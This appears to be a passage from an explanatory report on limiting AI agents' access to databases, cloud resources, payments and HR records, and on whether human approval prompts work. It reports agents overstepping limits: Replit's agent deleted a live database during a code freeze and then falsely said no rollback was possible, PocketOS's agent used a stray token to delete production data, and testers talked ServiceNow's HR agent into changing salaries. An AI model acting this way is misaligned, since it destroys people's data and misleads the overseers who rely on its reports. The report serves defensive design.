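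*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged one, for both agents' and people's work. Projects may be relying on the submitter's reputation to decide what to accept. That is reasonable when the submitter wrote the code, but a trusted developer's record is weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote and the developer only skimmed.

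*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues in which developers looked longer at code labeled as the work of a language model, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Their behavior also differed from their stated intentions. A company that asks its staff to take extra care with agents' code shouldn't assume that they will.

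All the evidence on merging comes from open-source projects, and companies may differ. GitHub counts an approval as a review even if the reviewer writes nothing, so the 79% of merged changes without a review or comment did not even have an approval. A company that enforces a required approval would rarely see this, because its records would show an approval for every change, whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds. To find out if review is keeping pace, the company would have to compare the time between request and approval with the size of the change, and check how many of the faults that later reached customers had passed a reviewer.

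## How may an agent change databases and cloud infrastructure?

A change to a database usually takes effect as soon as an agent makes it. New code can wait on a branch until a colleague has read it, but if an agent enters a price of $4 instead of $40 in a shop's live database, the next customer pays $4. Changes to cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, disks and networks a company rents from a provider, also usually take effect immediately. A single command can delete a disk and the database on it.

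### Why a bad write is hard to undo

Suppose the agent enters the wrong price for a kettle at 10 a.m., and somebody notices at 2 p.m. By then the shop has taken 300 orders, 25 of them for the kettle. Each kettle order has copied the price into an invoice, a payment and a tax entry, so correcting the price list still leaves 75 wrong records. The shop could restore a copy of the database from just before 10 a.m., but this would also erase the other 275 orders, which customers have already paid for.

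Most databases can group several writes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A program can cancel a transaction before it finishes, but afterwards the firm needs a copy of the old values to restore them. Deleting one record can also delete others linked to it. For example, developers often set up a database so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders.

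The database company Neon points out in a guide for developers that if an agent corrupts data or drops a table (deletes it and its contents), somebody has to fix the data before retrying the prompt. Otherwise the agent bases its next steps on the damaged records.

### Seven grades of access

A firm can choose from several levels of database access, listed here roughly from least to most risky. A role is a set of permissions that the database attaches to an account.

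| Grant | What the agent can do at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Work with query results that a developer pastes in | The developer pastes too much, or old data |
| Read-only role | Look up orders in the live database | It leaks customer data, or a heavy query slows the shop down |
| Read-only copy | Look up orders in a copy that follows the live database | It leaks customer data, or misses the latest orders |
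| Write access to a disposable copy | Try out any change on a copy that the shop can throw away | The change works on the copy but fails on live data |
| Reviewed migration scripts | Write a script that restructures the live database, for a person to check and run | The reviewer misses a line that deletes a column |
| Narrow stored operations | Call an operation that the shop's developers wrote, such as "change the address on one order" | It enters a wrong address that looks valid |
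| Direct production write | Run any command that its role permits | Anything that the role permits |

The right grade depends on the agent's job. A coding agent that adds a "gift message" field to orders can develop the change on a disposable copy of the database and then submit a migration script. The support agent makes only a few kinds of change, so narrow operations suit it better. It doesn't write its own commands in SQL, the language most databases use, so it can't delete a table. Google's GenAI Toolbox lets a company define these narrow operations in a configuration file, according to MintMCP, which sells a gateway for agents' connections.

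A migration script can do more damage in one run than a narrow operation such as an address change, but it runs only once, after somebody has read it. The support agent might change hundreds of addresses a day without review, so address changes need a cap on the total, as refunds do.

### What database providers allow by default

Several database companies publish MCP connectors that let agents query their products, and the default settings vary widely. According to AWS's documentation, the connector to its Aurora DSQL database is read-only unless someone starts it with "--allow-writes". AWS calls this protection "best-effort", because the connector rather than the database blocks the writes, and recommends using a read-only database role where possible. The same page gives "admin" as an example user name. A firm that copied this example would be relying on the connector alone, since the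 database would accept writes from an administrator.

MongoDB's connector allows writes by default, but MongoDB recommends turning on read-only mode and connecting as a database user who can only read, at least in production. It suggests considering limited write access for development, staging and isolated test systems, and for authorized administrative tasks. MongoDB's completed development ticket *Add user consent for the critical operations* covers confirmation requests before an agent deletes records or drops a database, and a setting to turn these requests off.

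Confirmation can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, the documentation for another database connector, no tool requires confirmation until the company lists it. Even then, the tool runs without confirmation if the agent's software doesn't support such requests. A company that lists the delete tool could therefore lose the protection by switching to a coding agent that doesn't support them. Microsoft's connector for its Azure cloud asks for confirmation by default before high-risk commands, such as those that return passwords, but its read-only mode is optional.

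Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, tells users not to link its connector to production. Yet most of the connector's tools are on by default, including one that runs SQL queries and one that applies migrations. Users who need real data can turn on a read-only mode, which is off by default and runs every query as a read-only database user. This mode is stronger than AWS's default because the database blocks writes even if the connector allows them.

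All of this shows what a company gets if it changes nothing. It doesn't show how many companies keep the defaults.

### Limits on cloud infrastructure

Cloud providers have a separate system of permissions for servers, disks and stored files. In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, whatever its task. An agent that can delete stored files might mistake production data for temporary files and delete it. AWS also warns that without central controls, developers often connect coding assistants with their own administrator credentials or even production roles.

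AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent roles for people. A developer can still choose the wrong role, so the security team can add a permission boundary, which limits the agent to actions that both the role and the boundary allow. If the role allows deleting any server but the boundary allows deleting only test servers, the agent can delete only test servers.

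A company can also set different rules for a developer and for an agent using the developer's account. Requests that pass through the connectors AWS runs carry a label that the company's access policy can check. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* gives an example policy that lets an agent read stored files but blocks any delete request that carries the label. The developer can still delete the files by hand.

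This works only if the agent uses the connector. AWS acknowledges that an agent with a command line can call its services directly. Those requests have no label, so the rule against deletion doesn't apply to them. The company using the agent therefore needs to limit the role's own permissions and use the label only as an additional check.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a broader restriction, a policy that blocks every tool that isn't marked as read-only. An administrator can apply it to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organization. An unmarked tool counts as able to write, so if someone forgets the label, the tool is blocked instead of making an unexpected change. The policy isn't on by default, and it can't control connectors that other companies provide.

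### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. He repeated this instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. When its database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. These affected live records because Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realized.

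When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without permission and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). It also told him that a rollback wouldn't work because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, typically kept up to seven days of history, and Replit could restore a database to any point in that period.

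SaaStr describes the agent's statement as deception, but also mentions a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It may just have produced a plausible answer. Either way, the effect could have been serious. If Lemkin had believed the agent for more than a week, the history he needed might have expired. He told Fortune that, knowing what he does now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

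Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within three days. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. According to SaaStr, Replit also improved its restore function and gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a code freeze, because it relies on the user to stay in it.

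According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. It can usually read live data through a read-only copy, and it makes changes in the development database. When the user publishes a new version, Replit works out which structural changes the production database needs, flags any that could remove data, and applies them only after the user approves. The user can first try the new version on a temporary copy of production. If someone deletes a whole production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days afterward.

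These controls are much stronger than a freeze announced in a chat. The weak point is now the user's approval, because many of Replit's users are not programmers. For example, when a user renames a column, Replit asks them to confirm the rename and deletes the column's data if they don't. A user who doesn't know what a column is may not understand the question.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. The founder of PocketOS gave his account in a post on X on April 25, 2026 (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and a Railway engineer gave the company's account three days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

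The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed every other action on the account.

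The agent then sent Railway one request, which deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane says it took nine seconds. Railway's API did not require confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging came to specify a production volume.

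Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. He restored it, but when people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from calendars, emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks.

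Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this on Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates his message Monday, perhaps because of a time difference. Leib also implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, but Crane's post and the AI Incident Database both date it to Friday, April 24.

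Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also describes the recovery as apparently complete, so early reports of a permanent three-month loss are out of date. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But PocketOS had been without the data for about two days by then. Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

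The two companies also give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that the request had deleted them, and Railway's own documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored. A backup that only the provider can see is of limited use to a customer in Crane's position, who can't plan around it or start the recovery.

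They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some covering a single project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Most of the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a token works, but not which actions it allows. If PocketOS needed a token to change the domains of its live service, even one limited to that environment might have been able to delete the live volume. Only tokens meant for outside apps offered more detailed permissions.

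Railway has since added a 48-hour wait before the older interface that the agent used permanently deletes a volume. Its dashboard already had this delay, but the older interface deleted volumes at once. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The delay is a good control because it works even when nobody approves or reads the request, but someone still has to notice the deletion in time. Staff would notice the loss of a live database within minutes, but if an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would be over before anyone came back to work.

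The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In a Railway help thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same kind of recovery after a command inside the database had deleted its tables. Someone replied that this was a very different scenario because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway has safeguards for. The customer's command left the volume in place, so there was no deleted volume to restore.

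Railway encourages customers to connect agents through its own MCP connector, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The PocketOS agent also didn't use the connector.

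### Who could have prevented the two deletions

Both agents had clear instructions not to do what they did. The controls that could have stopped them were missing, and the platforms were best placed to provide most of those controls.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control | A separate live database that the agent could not write to | A token limited to domain changes, and a delay before deletions |
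| Control that existed only as an instruction | The code freeze | Rules against destructive commands, in Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project settings |
| Who could have set the missing control | Replit | Railway |
| What the customer could have done | Kept real records out of an unfinished app | Kept the token where the agent couldn't find it, and a recent backup with another provider |

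Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions and called an old interface that did not delay deletions. Railway's changes suggest that Crane has the better case on deletion, since Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard and had no good reason to treat those made by programs differently. PocketOS was responsible for where it stored the token, although Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do.

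Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned these on, or whether Cursor asked for approval before it sent the request. If a developer had set Cursor to run commands without approval, some of the responsibility would shift back to PocketOS.

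Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to somebody's phone. This is more useful than a box that asks the user to type "DELETE", because an agent can type that too.

He treats the agent's written explanation as a confession. The explanation lists the rules the agent broke, which shows that those rules were in the text it received. But it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question. The Replit agent's statement that the data was gone was just as definite. Railway's record of the request and the token is better evidence of what happened, and anyone investigating a similar case should start with that kind of record.

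### Keeping test and production apart

PocketOS had a staging environment, but the deletion still reached production because the agent found a long-lived token that worked there. Separation can also fail when people try to avoid it because it slows their work. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepted the reasons for separate databases but called them "a little annoying" during active development, and asked how to go back. Another user suggested giving the published app the connection details of the development database. The agent can write to that database, so this would recreate the arrangement under which Lemkin lost his data.

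A firm that introduces separation also has to check its existing systems, because old arrangements can remain in place after the policy changes. On Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same database. An agent working on the copy could therefore change the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion at SaaStr.

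Companies must also decide what data to put in the test copy. Invented records are safe but may not reveal problems that occur only with real ones, such as a customer with no surname or an order from before the shop charged tax. A copy of the live database reveals these problems but gives the agent real names and addresses. Supabase recommends using invented or obscured test data. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent develop the migration with invented records, then have a person or a fixed script test it on a temporary copy of the live data that the agent can't open.

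A firm can check its separation by logging in to the environment where the agent runs, collecting every key and token it can find there, including those in unrelated files, and looking up what each one can change. At PocketOS, this would have turned up a token for managing domains that could also delete the production database.

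## How may an agent move money or change tickets and staff records?

Payments can be harder to reverse than changes to a database. A firm can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it needs the recipient or a bank to return a mistaken payment. Finance departments had strict controls long before AI agents, and most of these also work on agents. A small edit to a ticket or staff record can start an automated process that grants access or changes somebody's pay, so these edits can be more dangerous than they look.

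### Applying finance controls to an agent

Suppose a supplier invoices the shop $1,840 for boxes. One employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record and prepares the payment, and a colleague releases it. The payment system accepts only approved suppliers and rejects amounts over a limit. At the end of the month, somebody reconciles the accounts by comparing the shop's records with the bank statement and looking into any differences.

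An agent can prepare the payment and leave the release to a person. With some changes, the same controls suit agents that issue refunds or buy supplies:

| Control | Paying invoices | Issuing refunds | Buying supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | An employee releases each batch of payments | An employee approves refunds above the cap | An employee approves the order before the agent places it |
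| Payment limit | Per supplier and per month | Per refund and per day | A prepaid card with a small balance |
| Approved payees | Suppliers whose bank details the finance team has checked | Only the card that paid for the order | Sellers chosen by the shop |
| Reconciliation | Payments against orders and deliveries | Refunds against returned goods | Card statement against deliveries |

These controls work only if whoever prepares a payment can't change the information the controls rely on. If the agent can edit supplier records, a fraudulent email might get it to replace a supplier's bank details, and the next payment would go to the new account because the supplier is still listed as approved. The shop should therefore let an agent pay suppliers or edit their bank details, but not both.

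Reconciliation has a similar weakness. If the agent makes a payment and also writes the matching entry in the accounts, the two agree even when both are wrong. The bank statement agrees as well, because the money did leave the account. To find the error, somebody has to compare the payment with a record that the agent can't write to, such as the warehouse's list of deliveries.

A limit on single payments fails if the agent can split a bill. If the limit is $5,000 and the system rejects payment of a $12,000 invoice, the agent might send three payments of $4,000 to finish the task. A monthly limit for each supplier would stop this.

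An agent might pay the same bill twice if a payment request times out and it tries again, because the first payment may have gone through. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, and ignore a second request with the same label. The harness should create this label from the invoice number, because a model might generate a new one for each attempt. The accounts system should also reject any invoice number it has already paid.

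### A permitted payment that nobody authorized

A payment can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The firm permits payments to this vendor and the amount is within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, which is not part of the agent's task.

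The payment limit may not reflect the size of the commitment. Suppose the renewal costs $1,200 a year for three years and the agent's limit is $2,000. The payment system approves the first $1,200 payment because it is under the limit, but the firm is now committed to paying $3,600 in total.

An employee would probably ask before making a new commitment, but an agent may infer that renewing a contract helps with its task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, so that routine invoices can still go through. But it doesn't explain how a payment system would distinguish a routine invoice from a new commitment, which can't be done from the payee and amount alone.

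One solution is to require every payment to refer to a purchase order or contract that an employee has already approved. The system then accepts the invoice for boxes, which has a purchase order, but refuses the renewal, which has neither, so the agent has to ask. This works only if the agent can't create or approve orders itself. Firms also pay many bills, such as rent and electricity, without a purchase order, so somebody first has to enter those contracts in the system, with their amounts and end dates.

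The check also comes too late if the agent can accept a contract without paying. On many vendors' websites, a customer can click "renew" and receive the invoice a month later. The finance team can refuse to pay the invoice, but the firm may already be bound by the contract. The agent therefore shouldn't have a login that can accept terms on the vendor's site.

When the agent does ask for approval, the request needs to show what the firm would be agreeing to. OpenAI advises telling reviewers the proposed effect of an action as well as the name of the service. A request to "pay $1,200 to an approved vendor" looks routine, while "sign a three-year contract for $3,600" shows the reviewer that there is a decision to make.

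### How payment schemes record a person's authority

An agent that buys supplies makes a new commitment with every order. A prepaid card limits how much the agent can spend, but gives the seller no proof that anyone wanted the goods. Several new schemes are meant to provide this proof.

The most fully documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed. Its central element is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person has authorized an agent to do. Suppose the shop's office manager wants an agent to buy printer paper by Friday for no more than $600. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could run as follows:

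1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate contains the conditions on what to buy, and the payment mandate contains the conditions on how to pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the conditions to the manager, who signs them.
3. The agent finds a seller, which returns a signed description of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key. The open mandates identify this key, so another agent can't use them.
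5. The company that holds the payment details checks the payment mandate against the manager's conditions before it releases a credential for the payment. The seller checks the checkout mandate.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the manager is present, they can instead see the final order and sign it directly. In both cases, ordinary code has to make the checks, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the manager approved and what the seller accepted.

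The agent might try to use the same conditions twice and spend $1,200. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But this rule applies to the agent's software, so the company releasing the credentials should keep its own list of used mandates.

How well a mandate protects a firm also depends on how well its conditions describe the purchase. If they cover only the vendor and the amount, the unauthorized renewal in OpenAI's example would pass this check too.

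AP2 doesn't include an approver, which is a larger gap for a company. It defines five roles: the agent, the seller, the seller's payment processor, the provider of the payment credential, and the trusted surface. None of these roles covers a colleague who has to agree to the purchase or a system that stores the office manager's spending limit. The signature proves that the manager authorized the order, but not that the manager had the firm's permission to place it. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so a firm could require an internal approval number, but the companies that check the mandate would have to support it. It is simpler for the firm to approve the purchase before the manager signs.

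AP2 also does not cover delegation from one agent to another, which matters if one of the shop's agents chooses supplies and another pays for them. Its mandates authorize purchases, so they do little to control an agent that issues refunds.

### Shoppers first, companies later

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards such as passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls the company's payment standards building blocks for "the future of AI shopping". According to the FIDO Alliance, the version released alongside the donation added support for purchases made with no person present. Few firms seem to use AP2 yet. In late July 2026, Lumar, a vendor that checks whether websites are ready for agents, rated adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat on its page *AP2*.

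Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system it developed with Google, to the alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how a person gives consent, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and sellers each verify it. Each sees only the part it needs. Kaushik mentions enterprise use as one aim, but his examples mostly involve shopping.

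The card networks' schemes also began with shoppers. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenized versions of consumers' chosen cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A tokenized card replaces the real card number with a substitute, so the agent never needs the real one. The payment processor Fiserv has built Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, into its merchant platform and also supports Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, according to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*.

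In April, Visa (2026) launched a program in Asia Pacific that lets banks that issue its cards test purchases that agents make for consumers. Visa said in its announcement for Australia that the purpose was to examine how such payments "could be enabled", so the program was still at an early stage. In November, Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

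Schemes for business payments are less settled. Visa and Mastercard are competing to set the rules for how agents prove their identity and authority when paying companies' invoices, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Both have also joined the Agentic Payments Alliance, a group of about two dozen firms that hopes to standardize authorization, as American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* reports.

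Today, a company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers must set the approval rules in its own accounts system rather than leave them to a payment scheme. The schemes are more useful when the company is the seller, because a signed checkout mandate is evidence against a customer who later denies having authorized an agent's order.

### Letting an agent propose a change without making it

Ticketing, customer and personnel systems can usually restrict an account by record and field as well as by role. For example, a personnel system can limit an account to employees in one country, or let it edit an employee's address but not their salary.

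A workflow rule can also separate proposing a change from making it. The agent writes the new value into a request. Once somebody approves the request, an automated workflow uses its own credential to copy the value into the staff record. The agent therefore needs write access to requests but not to staff records.

A firm could divide an employee's record like this:

| Field | What the agent may do | Who approves it | Reason |
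|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred name | Change it | Nobody | The employee will notice a mistake and can correct it |
| Home address | Propose a change | The employee | It can affect tax as well as mail |
| Bank account | Propose a change | Payroll, after calling the employee | A mistake sends the next salary to somebody else |
| Manager | Propose a change | HR | The manager approves the employee's later requests |
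| Salary | Nothing | HR and finance, without the agent | The agent's other work doesn't require it |

Workflows use the "manager" field in a staff record to decide who approves leave, expenses and access, so an agent that can edit the field can choose the approver. This is easy to overlook because the field looks like ordinary information. Firms should protect any field that a workflow uses to route requests. They also need to lock a request once somebody has approved it, or the agent could change the amount afterward and the workflow would copy the new amount.

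Personnel records need more protection than most tickets. Lisa Highfield of the HR research firm McLean & Co. told TechTarget that putting IT and HR on a shared platform such as ServiceNow makes the two seem equivalent when they aren't. An IT agent's mistake leads to another ticket, but an HR agent's mistake on a critical issue can break employment rules or damage the relationship with an employee. Mistakes also spread, because even a name change can require updates in several systems.

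In its marketing, ServiceNow says its agents "move freely across your business, the way people do", unlike agents confined to one department's system. But the company also describes its AI "specialists" for HR, finance and other departments as limited to a role, according to Fortune (2026). Both descriptions can be true if an agent can start work in many departments but needs each department's permission to change that department's records.

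ServiceNow already divides some of its hiring workflows by job role. In an article on ServiceNow's site, Sharma describes one workflow that schedules interviews for recruiters and another that creates job requisitions (formal requests to fill a position) for hiring managers. This division is sensible because a wrongly scheduled interview wastes an hour, while a requisition may commit the firm to another salary. A budget holder still needs to approve the requisition before anyone advertises the job.

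### When a ticket starts something else

A ticket may look like a message, but changing it can trigger actions in other systems. Suppose a new employee in marketing asks for access to the shop's sales reports. Somebody opens a ticket in the category "access request", and the employee's manager sets its status to "approved". A workflow then adds the employee to the group that can open the reports. The workflow does this with its own credential, which can change the access of everyone in the company.

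If an agent may edit every field in the ticket, it can set the status to "approved" itself. The workflow then changes the person's access, which the agent has no permission to do directly. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the workflow as the deputy.

Before letting an agent edit a field, a firm therefore has to know which workflows the edit can start. In this case, the agent could write the description and suggest a category, while the workflow checks for approval in a separate record that only managers can write to. OpenAI similarly says that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the firm and administering the service carry different risks, so approving a connection to the ticketing system shouldn't approve all four.

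An agent can also gain power without any change to its permissions. Suppose the IT department later adds a workflow that orders a laptop whenever a ticket gets the label "new employee". The agent could already add labels, but now adding that one can cost the shop $1,500. Whoever adds a workflow should check which agents can start it.

Even routine tickets can have serious effects. The Daily Perspective's *The IT Help Desk Bot That Won't Make Stuff Up* (2026) reports ServiceNow's claim that its own agent handles more than 90% of the company's first-level IT support tickets, including password resets, and passes on those it can't resolve. The figure doesn't measure accuracy. A password reset sent to the wrong person gives them a colleague's account and everything it can open. A firm can reduce this risk by sending resets only to a phone number or address already on record, and by not letting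 the agent change those contact details.

Agents that maintain the ticketing platform need the closest control, because they may be able to change the rules that restrict everyone else. King and Mendis's company built an agent for implementation and maintenance work (*We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, 2026). In early 2025 the agent operated ServiceNow through a web browser, and the company later connected it directly to the software's interfaces through MCP.

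The direct connection was meant to make the agent faster, but it can also make the agent easier to restrict. An agent in a browser can try every button that appears for its account, while a direct connection can leave out whole operations, such as editing an approval rule. Changes to approval rules should go through change management, whichever route the agent uses.

### The salary test at ServiceNow

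During an internal security test in 2025, ServiceNow staff talked an AI agent the company had built for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with Analytics India Magazine, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026). Cross doesn't specify whether the test changed live salaries or copies.

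The agent had access to a function that could write to the compensation database. It wasn't supposed to use the function, but nothing prevented it. Cross's summary of the article misleadingly describes the agent as having "read access" to salary records. If the database had enforced read-only access, the agent's request would have failed no matter how the agent was persuaded to make it.

ServiceNow's later changes are less clear. Despite its title, Cross's article doesn't identify a specific fix. It recommends listing every agent's data and tools, putting the strictest controls on agents that can change financial or personnel records, and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. It also recommends testing and approving changes to an agent's instructions and tools as carefully as changes to production software. But the article mixes Casey's views with its own advice, so these recommendations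 aren't a reliable list of what ServiceNow did.

The article also mentions AI Control Tower, a ServiceNow product that tracks agents, manages their access and looks for unusual behavior. The product doesn't seem to be a response to the salary test in particular. According to CX Today's *ServiceNow Ran Agentic AI on Itself. Here’s What Happened…*, ServiceNow first built it for its own use because teams were creating agents independently, which led to duplication, rising costs and security risks.

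ServiceNow has since described a more gradual way to contain agents, in which the response depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*). For an HR agent, this could mean withdrawing its access to pay while still letting it answer questions about leave. The company added more agent controls in October, but the timing alone doesn't show that the salary test prompted them.

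The test is one case, described secondhand, so it can't show how often HR agents can be misled. It does show that an agent built for harmless requests can have access to a dangerous function, and that its builders may find out only by trying to misuse the agent. A firm can find the same fault without repeating the test by listing every function the agent's credential allows, including those the agent isn't supposed to use. It can then remove the ones the agent's work doesn't require.

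Some firms will want an agent to help with salaries, for example by preparing annual raises. The agent could write proposals for HR and finance to approve, and the payroll system could reject any salary outside the approved range for the job. If approved changes take effect only at the next monthly payroll, the firm also has some time to catch a mistake before it pays anyone the wrong amount.

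## Does human approval of each action work?

When a firm puts an action in the "approval required" class, it relies on somebody to read each request and refuse the bad ones. The usual tool is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action. For example, before the shop's support agent makes a $180 refund, it could show a supervisor the amount and the customer's name and wait for a click.

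People grant nearly all approval requests, and the most direct test so far suggests that they approve most of the dangerous ones too. The evidence comes from developers who use coding agents and from people in simulations, so it may not apply to finance or HR staff who approve real payments. Some of it comes from companies that sell an alternative to human approval.

### Forms of approval

A prompt before every action is only one way to involve a person.

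| Form | When the person decides | At the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Just before the action | A supervisor approves every refund | People tire of the prompts |
| Standing rules | Before the agent starts | Refunds to the original card are allowed, and refunds to any other card never are | A rule may not fit a later case |
| Approval of a plan | After the agent has proposed its steps | A supervisor approves "refund these 12 late orders" | The agent may depart from the plan |
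| One confirmation at the end | After the work, but before it takes effect | A supervisor releases all the day's refunds together | An early mistake can spoil everything after it |
| Review by a second model | Only if the model refers a case to a person | A second model compares each refund with the worker's request | The model may misjudge what the worker wanted |

A confirmation at the end of a task controls writes only if the system holds them until then, as a pull request holds code changes. If the agent has already issued the refunds, the supervisor can only try to get the money back. People may also dislike confirming only at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way, since one early error can force a restart.

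### What the 93% figure shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, but doesn't give the number of users or prompts counted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. If 2 of an agent's 200 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who approves 93% refuses 14 requests, which could include both harmful ones. If the refusals are unrelated to harm, though, an average of 1.86 of the 2 harmful requests get through.

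The figure also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to permit practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. This difference is a better hint that people approve actions without reading the prompts. Users may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because it is dangerous, but they still have to read it to decide that.

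### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also directly tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, about 1.7 of the 2 harmful requests in the example would get through. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on.

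The testers weren't risking their own code or customers, so an engineer might take more care with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making review by a model the default. Still, the study is better evidence than an approval rate, because it measures how people responded to requests known to be bad.

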